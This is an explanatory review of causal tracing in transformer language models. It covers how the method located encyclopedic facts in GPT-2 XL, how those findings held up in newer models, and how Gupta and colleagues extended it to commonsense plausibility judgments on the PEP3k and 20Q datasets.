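# Causal tracing of commonsense knowledge in transformer language models

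## What is causal tracing, and what did it find for encyclopedic facts?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model an answer depends on. An experimenter damages the input until the model no longer gives the answer, restores one internal state to its original value, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. If a lot returns, that state carried information the answer depends on. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the method for encyclopedic facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). These facts are statements about a named entity that usually have one correct completion, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Their traces pointed to a fairly small region of the network. Editing methods such as MEMIT built on this result by rewriting weights in that region to change the model's answers.

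Besides encyclopedic facts, a language model has to get a lot of commonsense knowledge right. This is general knowledge of what things are like and what can happen, such as whether a man can swallow a paintball, and a sentence that tests it can usually be completed in many acceptable ways. Localization is the claim that a piece of knowledge or a behaviour depends mainly on a small, identifiable part of the network. The best-known evidence for localization comes from encyclopedic facts, so it helps to know what causal tracing measured, and how well the finding has held up in newer models, before extending the claim to common sense.

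### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". The model then turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the main OpenAI model studied in the 2022 work, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

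The vector at token *i* after layer *l* is a hidden state, written *h*. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to what was there before:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Attention computes its update from the previous layer's states at this token and earlier ones, and only attention moves information between positions. The MLP layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final token to predict the next token, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

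GPT-2 and similar models are autoregressive, so the hidden state at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the hidden state at "le" can depend on "The Space Needle" but not on "is in the city of". So whatever the model computes at "le" is about the Space Needle in general, not its city in particular. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) say that autoregressive models recall a fact by accumulating attributes of the entity at the subject's positions, then selecting the relevant one at the final position.

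### Three runs on one fact

Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) plots an easy-to-follow example, using the Space Needle prompt above with "Seattle" as the correct answer.

In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter stores every hidden state. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.

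In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") before the first layer. Meng and colleagues made the standard deviation of the noise three times that of the embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model still has a question about a city but has lost most of the information about which landmark the question concerns. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

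The last run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one chosen token and layer, the experimenter overwrites the damaged hidden state with the stored clean one and lets all later computation proceed from there. Suppose that the probability of "Seattle" now rises to 0.601. (This number is invented for the example; the other two are real.)

Two differences summarise the runs. Write P[*o*] for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\*[*o*] for the corrupted run, and P\*, clean *h*[*o*] for the corrupted run with one state restored:

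- Total effect: TE = P[*o*] − P\*[*o*] = 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922
- Indirect effect: IE = P\*, clean *h*[*o*] − P\*[*o*] = 0.601 − 0.001 = 0.600

So restoring this one state recovers 0.600/0.922, or about 65%, of what the noise removed. Hase and colleagues use this ratio to compare facts, and Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use it to compare models because the drop caused by the noise varies widely between them.

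Each restoration gives one IE, so a full trace produces a grid with one value for each token at each layer. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens, so tracing it in a model with 28 layers takes 9 × 28 = 252 restorations. The average indirect effect (AIE) of a cell is its mean IE over many statements, with the tokens lined up by role, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt. If restoring the last subject token at layer 15 gives IEs of 0.600, 0.090 and 0.000 for three statements (invented numbers again), the AIE there is 0.230.

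The effects of individual cells do not add up to the total effect, because a clean state at layer 15 already contains whatever layer 14 contributed, so restoring either one can recover the same probability. Unlike a whole hidden state, a single MLP or attention output is usually too small an update to recover anything on its own, so experimenters restore a window of neighbouring layers together, ten of them in the original work. An MLP peak "at layer 17" therefore refers to the effect of restoring a band from about layer 13 to layer 22.

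Tracing a window of several layers at once can give misleading results. Guo and colleagues traced a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words using context from both sides. With ten-layer windows, they found two peaks at the subject, one in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. When they traced one layer at a time, no MLP layer in either band contributed more than about 0.03 of the total effect. They attributed the later peak to many small, redundant contributions accumulated within the window.

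### What the traces showed in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject cut the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring hidden states had large effects at two places in the grid. One was the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction from that position. The other, a new finding, was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, had an AIE of 8.7 points, a little under half of the total drop caused by the noise. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at this early site, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention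 mattered more.

When an experimenter restores a clean hidden state at layer 5, every later layer at that token receives better input, so part of the recovered probability comes from what those layers add. Severed tracing separates the contributions of the later MLP and attention layers. The experimenter records the MLP outputs at the token during the corrupted run, then restores the clean hidden state while forcing the MLP layers at that token to produce the recorded outputs. Any remaining effect must have bypassed those layers. For example, if restoring layer 5 normally gave an IE of 0.30 but gave only 0.05 with the MLP layers severed (invented figures), then 0.25 of that 0.30 depended on later MLP computation. The test for attention is the same, except that the experimenter holds the attention outputs at their corrupted values.

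In GPT-2 XL, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLP layers were disabled, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Disabling attention produced no such transition. This suggests that the middle MLP layers make an essential change to the subject's representation. Clean states below those layers would then matter mainly as their input, while states above them would already include the change.

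From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties that the model memorised about it. In their account, these outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

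The early site describes the typical fact, but the average over 1,000 facts hides a good deal of variation. In one of the original traces, about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows" and not the end of the name. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Many of these facts had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that ROME (the single-fact editor from the 2022 paper) and MEMIT edit. Hase and colleagues also opened a separate dispute over whether tracing should guide editing at all.

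### MLP layers as key-value memories

Why would facts sit in MLP layers in the first place? Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had already offered an answer. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function *f* between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

The rows of *K* are the keys, and the rows of *V* are the values. The layer compares its input *x* with every key to get one coefficient per key, then outputs the sum of the values weighted by those coefficients. An input that strongly matches a key retrieves the corresponding value, much as in a lookup table, except that many entries contribute at once. MLP layers have room for many entries. They hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and each layer typically has four times as many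 keys as the hidden state has dimensions, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes when it restates this view.

Any two-matrix network has this form, so the formula alone proves little. The evidence came from examining what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns, and the students found at least one for every key. For example, a key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers generally responded to surface wording, and keys in the upper layers responded to topics.

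The evidence for the values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the passage that most strongly triggered the corresponding key. In the upper layers, the words matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority of cases. In the lower layers they almost never matched. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. So even on the key-value view, one should not expect to find a single fact stored in a single neuron.

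Meng and colleagues kept the idea but, instead of working neuron by neuron, treated the whole second matrix, *W*, as a linear associative memory, in which *Wk* ≈ *v* holds for many key-value pairs at once. For the Space Needle, *k* is the pattern of activation inside the MLP layer at the subject's last token, and *v* is the output that carries properties such as being in Seattle. To change the fact, they compute a new value *v*\* and adjust *W* so that *Wk* = *v*\*, while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. MEMIT extends this kind of change to many facts and spreads it over several layers.

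### The same question in newer models

The original traces covered only GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended them on 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters: five from the GPT family, three of Meta's LLaMA models, five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further. They used 100 facts that the models completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits.

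The restoration results differed between models. In GPT and LLaMA models, the AIE at the last subject token was high in the early MLP layers, much as before. In Qwen models, and in the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the early attention layers stood out. To measure how concentrated the effect was, Choe and colleagues computed a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, over the layers of each model. In the small Qwen and DeepSeek models, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer.

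Severed tracing did not agree. The researchers severed the layers where each model's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the AIE disappeared:

| Model | Where restoration had most effect | AIE lost, attention severed | AIE lost, MLP severed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | early MLP | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | early MLP | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | early attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
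| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | early attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as heavily as LLaMA does, and hardly at all on attention. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the method, because information can flow around a blocked attention layer by other paths but can't flow around a severed MLP layer. That may well be right about attention, but it doesn't account for the 83.55% loss, which is large.

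To get a clearer answer, they ran a knockout test. At the last subject token, they set the output of either attention or the MLP to zero across five consecutive layers, then collected the model's 50 top-ranked tokens. They compared these tokens with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. A token counted as a hit if its similarity in meaning to one of those words, measured with a separate language model called Sentence-BERT, was at least 0.7, about the similarity of "computer" and "laptop". The "objects rate" is the share of tokens that were hits. Knocking out early MLP layers sharply reduced this rate in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models of similar size, knocking out early attention also reduced it sharply.

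The objects rate measures how much subject-related vocabulary the model can still produce, which is a looser test than whether it gets the fact right. The differences between model families are also less neat than the headline result suggests. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost the most when early attention was removed, as a Qwen model would. GPT-2 Large showed a clear early attention effect under restoration, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model depended on both attention and MLP, and the 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results. Across the Qwen family as a whole, restoration showed that early MLP and early attention both contributed.

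Nobody has explained the difference. Choe and colleagues found that the Qwen pattern remained for 100 facts whose subjects are a single token. They were testing a version of the idea that early attention merely gathers the pieces of a long name into its last token, and that Qwen models do this more abruptly than others. A single-token subject has no pieces to gather. Differences in MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not match the results either.

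Later traces of Qwen2.5-7B mostly support the view that attention contributes alongside the MLP layers rather than instead of them. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 prompts through the model and found a strong MLP effect in the middle layers at the last subject token, plus a strong attention effect in roughly layers 1 to 5. Using facts from a pool of 1,209, Park and Jo found that LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B share the early-to-middle MLP site, with early attention making a secondary contribution in Qwen. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based method related to causal tracing and found both early MLP and early attention active at the entity's tokens in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Together, these results strongly support the original finding about position, but not the claim that only the MLP layers are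 involved.

Many large models now replace each MLP layer with a block of smaller "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether one expert accounts for the effect of restoring such a block. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, a single expert in layer 44 accounted for about half of the block's average effect. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the expert they had singled out had less effect than other active experts in the same layer, and only the active pair together stood out. They intervened at the last token of the prompt, so the result applies to the late site, and they did not test the subject's tokens.

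In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) present the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with a strict reading of localization. For 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject's representation must pass through for the model to keep its answer. Recall finished early, on average by about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen3, which fits the older traces. But it normally took several layers, and 33% of the sets in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer in between. For about four facts in five, they could also force the model to reach the same answer through a different, deeper set of layers, though they leave open whether it ever uses these backup routes without intervention.

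## How can commonsense knowledge be put in a form that can be traced?

Traces of encyclopedic facts usually track the probability of one correct answer, such as "Seattle" for the Space Needle prompt. Most commonsense knowledge has no single correct answer. After "People eat", a model can reasonably continue with "rice", "meat", "bread" or almost any other food. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023), the main attempt to trace and edit this kind of knowledge, gives the example of an apple, which can be green or red but not transparent.

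Suppose a model gives "rice" a probability of 0.04 after "People eat" and spreads another 0.50 over other foods (invented numbers). Adding noise to "People" lowers "rice" to 0.01 and raises "bread" by 0.03. A trace of "rice" would record a loss of three quarters, although the total probability of things that people eat has not changed. Even different wordings of the same answer compete for probability in this way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what to use for submerging oneself in water. The listed answer is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is just as good.

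An experimenter could add up the probabilities of all acceptable completions, but nobody has a full list of what people eat. Knowing that apples are not transparent means ruling out a completion, but a low probability for "transparent" is weak evidence of that knowledge, since a model would also give a low probability to a word that is merely rare.

### Truth, typicality and plausibility

"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true because it matches how things are. "A man swallows a paintball" is not about any particular man, so there is nothing to check it against. One can ask whether such a thing could happen, which is a question of plausibility, or whether it is the sort of thing that usually happens, which is a question of typicality. Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, separate the two with three objects that a man might swallow:

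| A man swallows… | Typical? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| a candy | yes | yes |
| a paintball | no | yes |
| a desk | no | no |

A model trained to predict text learns a good deal about the first column. The second is harder to learn from text, partly because people seldom write down what is obvious. Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* that "a person dying" is more likely to appear in writing than "a person breathing", though breathing is far more common.

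Even in recent models, the probability of a sentence is an unreliable measure of its plausibility, at least when word associations favor the less plausible sentence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences that differ in one word, such as the word for who discovered a cure for a disease. A doctor is typical, a patient or a guest is unusual but possible, and a medication or a stamp is impossible, because only a living agent can discover something. Some pairs set a possible word unrelated to the rest of the sentence, such as "guest", against an impossible but related one, such as "medication". In another such pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. On these pairs, every model tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

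### From completion to verdict

Gupta and colleagues ask the model to classify a whole statement, with a subject, a verb and an object, as True or False instead of asking it to complete one. For example, the correct continuation of "A man swallows a paintball:" is "True". Because there is again a single right answer, causal tracing can follow its probability as it did for "Seattle".

"True" here means "plausible". A statement can be labeled true even if it has never described a real event, and the label applies equally to a person swallowing candy and a person swallowing a paintball. Porada and colleagues treat plausibility as a matter of degree, so a dentist breathing helium is less plausible than a person breathing air. A two-way label discards those differences.

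### PEP3k and 20 Questions

The statements come from two existing datasets. Wang and colleagues built one of them, PEP3k (Physical Event Plausibility), to cover events that are physically possible or impossible regardless of how often people mention them. They started with 150 verbs and 450 nouns, all very concrete, and asked crowdworkers to pair subjects with verbs and verbs with objects in both plausible and implausible ways. They told the workers to include unusual pairings as well as ordinary ones and to ignore metaphor. The researchers then combined the pairs at random into subject-verb-object triples and had five workers label each triple.

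They kept 3,062 of the 4,000 triples they had labelled, half plausible and half implausible. Five workers voted yes or no on each triple, and all five agreed on 90% of those kept. Typical plausible triples are "chef bake cookie" and "dog close door", and typical implausible ones are "fish throw elephant" and "marker fuse house".

The labels record people's intuitions, some of which depend on fine distinctions. Workers judged it plausible for a bear to hug a man but not for a horse to, and they tended to think it plausible to create a skyscraper but not a mountain. To match the labels, a model therefore needs information about size, dexterity and what is man-made, and it has to separate plausible from implausible events where the workers did.

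20 Questions, or 20Q, was originally a record of crowdworkers playing the guessing game. Each entry has a topic, a question and one of five answers: always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never. Porada and colleagues turned the simplest questions into triples by replacing "it" with the topic and other personal pronouns with "person". For example, "Can you eat it?", asked about a carrot, becomes "person eat carrot". They labelled a triple implausible if the answer was "never" and plausible otherwise, and dropped cases where only two of three annotators had chosen "never". This left 5,096 triples, half of them plausible. "Whale breathe air" and "wolf wear collar" are labelled plausible, and "cat hatch egg" and "armrest breathe air" implausible.

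20Q counts "rarely" as plausible, so its cut-off is close to impossibility, as PEP3k's is. But it covers more than physical events. For example, it labels the triple "kid like marmalade" as plausible. Some labels in the combined material are open to argument. Gupta and colleagues' data labels "Furnishings make noise" as False, although chairs can creak.

Gupta and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model much larger than GPT-2, to turn the triples into grammatical English sentences. For example, "Man swallow paintball" became "A man swallows a paintball".

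Porada and colleagues had divided each dataset into equal validation and test halves. Gupta and colleagues randomly split the validation half into a Training Set (80%) and an Edit Validation Set (20%), according to their code's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. They used the test half as the Edit Set.

| Split | PEP3k | 20Q | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Set | 1,225 | 2,006 | base-finetuning |
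| Edit Validation Set | 306 | 507 | causal tracing and choosing edit settings |
| Edit Set | 1,531 | 2,548 | testing edits with those settings |

The PEP3k figures add up to 3,062 and the 20Q figures to 5,061. The 20Q total is 35 short of the full dataset, and the missing statements are all from the validation half. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it is too small to matter much.

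### Why GPT-2 needed training first

The obvious first experiment was to trace the pretrained model as it stood. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL each statement followed by "True or False?" and took whichever of the two words had the higher probability as its answer. On the Edit Validation Set, the model did about as well as a coin toss:

| GPT-2 XL | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 51.30% | 51.87% |
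| Pretrained, corrected for answer-word frequency | 52.94% | not reported |
| Base-finetuned | 77.12% | 73.96% |

One possible culprit was a built-in preference for one of the answer words. A model that finds "True" a likelier word than "False" in general will tend to choose it whatever the statement. The correction in the second row, which Holtzman and colleagues devised, divides the probability of each answer *y* after the full prompt *x* by its probability after a neutral prompt from the same task:

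$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

In an invented example, a model gives "True" a probability of 0.06 and "False" 0.03 after a statement, but 0.08 and 0.02 after the bare question "True or False?" Dividing each word's first probability by its second gives scores of 0.75 for "True" and 1.5 for "False". The corrected answer is "False", because the statement made "False" more likely than usual and "True" less likely. On PEP3k, the correction raised the number of correct answers by about five out of 306, so a preference for one word can't have been the main problem. Holtzman and colleagues also had mixed results with yes-or-no questions. On BoolQ, a set of such questions about short passages, their correction lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model they tested from 58.5% to 53.5%.

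GPT-2 XL's failure on this sort of question does not show that it has no knowledge of plausibility. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, warn that such a failure is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested, because the model also has to interpret the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes a similar case for small models, and GPT-2 XL is small by current standards.

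The gap between the probabilities a model assigns to sentences and its answers to direct questions about them can be large. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested the base version of Mistral 7B on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The model gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability in 82% of pairs. When asked directly whether each sentence was plausible, it judged both sentences correctly in only 14% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing.

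On the datasets that Gupta and colleagues used, however, sentence probabilities do not help much either. Porada and colleagues scored the events with the probabilities that RoBERTa, another pretrained model, assigned to their subjects and objects. A randomly chosen plausible event outscored a randomly chosen implausible one 56% of the time on PEP3k and 57% on 20Q, where 50% is chance. Both datasets include many events that are plausible but odd, which is where text statistics help least. GPT-2 XL probably failed partly because of the awkward question format and partly because the material is difficult, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

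Causal tracing uses only statements that the model classifies correctly. If a model is right half the time by luck, restoring its internal states mostly restores lucky guesses. Gupta and colleagues found no localized pattern in the pretrained model, so they trained GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL on the Training Set with the usual next-token objective. Each training sequence consisted of a statement, a colon and its label. This step is called base-finetuning, and they traced and edited the base-finetuned model. For GPT-2 XL, base-finetuning took 20 passes through the PEP3k training data and 10 through 20Q.

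An accuracy of 77% is well above chance but not impressive for PEP3k. In 2018 Wang and colleagues reached 76% with a small neural network that used word vectors and hand-collected facts about each object's size, weight and rigidity. They reached 68% with the word vectors alone. The comparison is loose because they had more than twice as many training examples.

A more serious worry is that the model may have learned word patterns in the training data instead of commonsense knowledge. *Plausibility Vaccine* (Chmura, Dauvet and Sabry, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Porada and colleagues that the accuracy of trained plausibility models depends heavily on how much of the test vocabulary appeared in training. PEP3k has only 150 verbs and 450 nouns, so the average verb occurs about eight times in the 1,225 training statements and the average noun about five. A model could learn that statements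 with "fuse" tend to be False and do fairly well while ignoring nouns such as "marker" or "house". The traces would then show where the network stores that pattern.

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether base-finetuning added knowledge or only taught GPT-2 to report what it had. One hint comes from Chmura and colleagues, who froze the weights of three small language models and trained only a classifier and add-on modules, some of them on physical properties such as size and weight. Their best setup reached only 54% to 57% on PEP3k and 63% to 66% on 20Q. If the models already had the knowledge and only needed to learn to report it, one might expect higher accuracy, although these models were smaller than GPT-2 XL and of a different type.

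### What the trace now measures

Causal tracing is calculated in the same way, with the correct label in place of the correct object, but the range of possible effects is smaller. Noise that removes the information about the landmark could reduce the probability of "Seattle" almost to zero, because thousands of other words are possible. A base-finetuned model still has only two likely answers when noise removes the information about the statement. If it then gives each a probability of 0.50, and the correct label's clean probability was 0.92, the total effect is 0.42. This is less than half the effect for "Seattle", even though the noise has destroyed all the relevant information.

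The model may also favor one label under noise, whatever the statement. In an invented example, noise always makes it give "False" a probability of 0.80. For a plausible statement, the probability of the right answer then drops from 0.92 to 0.20, a total effect of 0.72. For an implausible one, it drops only from 0.92 to 0.80, an effect of 0.12. The noise did the same damage in both cases, so an average effect means little unless it includes a fair mix of True and False statements.

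The traceable statements, which are those the model classified correctly, also include some lucky guesses. GPT-2 XL classified 236 of the 306 PEP3k statements correctly (77.12%) and 70 incorrectly. If all the errors came from random guesses between the two labels, about 70 other guesses would have been correct, making up about 30% of the traceable statements. The same calculation gives 35% for 20Q. This is a simplification, since real models are rarely either certain or guessing at random. Tracing a factual answer such as "Seattle" mostly avoids the problem, because a random guess would rarely name the right city.

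The recasting also moves the object, which is the answer in an encyclopedic trace, into the prompt, where it becomes part of the evidence. In "A man swallows a paintball", replacing "paintball" with "desk" reverses the verdict, and changing the subject or verb might too. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the corruption three times, adding noise to the subject, the verb and the object in turn.

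## In which layers does causal tracing place plausibility judgments?

Gupta and colleagues found that plausibility judgments depend heavily on early layers at whichever word the noise corrupts. The pattern was much the same in GPT-2 Large (36 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers). In GPT-2 XL, the effect peaked in earlier layers than it does for encyclopedic facts. But the pattern appeared only after base-finetuning, so it is hard to tell whether the early layers supply common sense, something the finetuning added, or just the meanings of the words.

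### The maps before and after training

Gupta and colleagues traced the statements in the Edit Validation Set that each base-finetuned model had labelled correctly. In PEP3k, Large had labelled 230 of the 306 statements correctly and XL 236. In 20Q, each model had labelled roughly 370 of the 507 correctly. For each model and dataset, they drew nine maps, one for each combination of a damaged word (subject, verb or object) and a restored component (hidden state, MLP output or attention output).

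The maps of the base-finetuned models show strong effects in two places. One is the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. Any task would produce this late site, because restoring the token's final-layer state fully recovers the original prediction, as Meng and colleagues point out. Restoring the state a few layers lower works almost as well, because most of the information behind the judgment has already reached the last token.

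Causal tracing also places plausibility judgments at the damaged word itself, in the lower layers. When the word has several tokens, the effect is stronger at its last token than at its first. On PEP3k, Gupta and colleagues found that restoring MLP outputs at this early site in GPT-2 XL produced a peak AIE of 8.5 to 18.4 percentage points, depending on the damaged word. Restoring attention outputs produced 2.9 to 5.6 points. The MLP effect was about three to four and a half times the attention effect, similar to the ratio of four for encyclopedic facts. Gupta and colleagues do not report the average total effect, so it is unclear what share of the lost probability these peaks recover.

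For the pretrained GPT-2 XL, the map shows no such pattern on either dataset. Gupta and colleagues call it chaotic and conclude that strong causal patterns are associated with high task performance. That is plausible, but they also worded the prompts differently for the two models, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why a model near chance can't give a clear map

A model that always answers "True" would get half of a balanced dataset right. Adding noise to "paintball" would not change its answer, so restoring a clean state would have no effect. Its causal tracing map would be blank even if its layers held detailed information about what people can swallow, because the method detects only information that the answer depends on.

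Pretrained GPT-2 XL was close to this situation. It labelled 157 of the 306 PEP3k statements correctly and 149 incorrectly. If each error again implies one lucky guess, only about eight of its correct answers were real judgments, compared with about 166 for the base-finetuned model. An average over eight real judgments and 149 lucky guesses would look chaotic whichever layers held the knowledge.

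Small total effects make causal traces hard to read even when the model knows the answers. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise on encyclopedic facts to a third of its usual size, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became so small that they had difficulty seeing the effects of individual states. The blank map is therefore poor evidence that pretrained GPT-2 XL lacks a localized store of common sense, or that base-finetuning created one.

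### What happens when the MLP layers are severed

Gupta and colleagues also ran severed tracing on the base-finetuned GPT-2 XL with PEP3k statements, freezing either the MLP or the attention outputs at the damaged word. Severing the MLP layers removed much of the effect of restoring clean states in the early layers but made little difference in higher layers. Severing attention did not cause a comparable reduction in the early layers.

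Meng and colleagues had found the same kind of transition for encyclopedic facts at around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the layer they chose to edit. For plausibility judgments, the transition came much earlier, which suggests that early MLP layers are essential for processing the damaged word.

Severing freezes the MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run, so they add damaged information back to the restored state. Some of the loss may come from this damage rather than from the missing computation, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. A state restored at layer 2 receives more of these damaged outputs than one restored at layer 20, so this effect could produce a gap in the early layers for almost any task. It would not by itself explain why the gap closes sooner for plausibility than for facts.

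### How much earlier than encyclopedic facts?

The two sets of traces use the same architecture, but a good deal else differs:

| GPT-2 XL | Encyclopedic facts | Plausibility judgments (PEP3k) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | pretrained only | base-finetuned |
| Statements traced | 1,000 | 236 |
| Possible answers | any word | in practice, "True" or "False" |
| Damaged words | subject | subject, verb or object |
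| Layer with highest AIE | 15 | 5 for the subject and verb, 12 for the object |

Plausibility judgments can fairly be described as peaking earlier than encyclopedic facts only for the subject and verb in GPT-2 XL. Those peaks are near layer 5, about a tenth of the way up the network, while the encyclopedic peak is at layer 15, about a third of the way up. The object's peak is only three layers from the encyclopedic one, a small difference given that the MLP and attention maps use ten-layer windows. In GPT-2 Large, the peaks range from layer 4 to layer 12 of 36, and layer 12 is at the same relative depth as the encyclopedic peak in XL. The right comparison for Large would be Meng and colleagues' traces of facts in that model, which show an early site at a different depth from the one in XL.

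Even there, the cause may be something other than the kind of knowledge, such as the length of the damaged phrase. "The Space Needle" has four noisy tokens. Restoring the last one at the bottom of the network leaves the other three damaged, and the state at that token carries clean information about the whole name only after several layers have gathered it. The noun "man" is probably a single token, so restoring its state at the very bottom removes nearly all the noise before it spreads to other tokens. This guarantees some effect in the lowest layers, whatever the task. Phrase length is probably not the whole explanation, because it would put the highest effect at the very bottom, and the measured peaks are several layers up. But Gupta and colleagues did see a small extra peak in the initial layers when they damaged the object, as one would expect if phrase length mattered.

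The choice of damaged word may matter too. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traces factual statements by adding noise to the relation, the part that links subject and object, instead of to the subject. It selects the fifth MLP layer for editing based on these traces. The relation is the closest counterpart to the verb in "A man swallows a paintball", so an early peak at the verb may have little to do with common sense. The choice of word can't explain the early peak at the subject, because Meng and colleagues also damaged the subject.

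The encyclopedic benchmark also depends on the tracing method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the GPT-2 XL traces on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using five-layer windows. With Gaussian noise on the subject, they found a clear MLP peak around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak was much weaker and no longer stood out. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

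They suspect that noise puts the network into states it never met in training, and so disrupts some of its mechanisms as well as removing the information. They do not claim that results from noise are illusory, but they recommend swapping words where possible. Gupta and colleagues used noise throughout, though plausibility statements are well suited to word swaps. An experimenter could replace an object that a man can swallow with one that he can't, keep the number of tokens the same, and trace which states, when restored, switch the answer from "False" back to "True".

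Zhang and Nanda also advise against measuring effects in probability. They prefer the difference between the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, of the right answer and a wrong one. On facts, the choice changed which tokens looked important. Under noise, the summed effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times that at the middle subject tokens in probability, but only 0.77 times in logit difference. For a True-or-False task, the problem is smaller. If the other words get almost no probability, then

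$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where *d* is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect labels. A higher *d* always means a higher probability, so within one statement both measures rank the layers in the same order. Averages can still differ. Raising *d* from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.10, so the AIE gives more weight to statements near the borderline.

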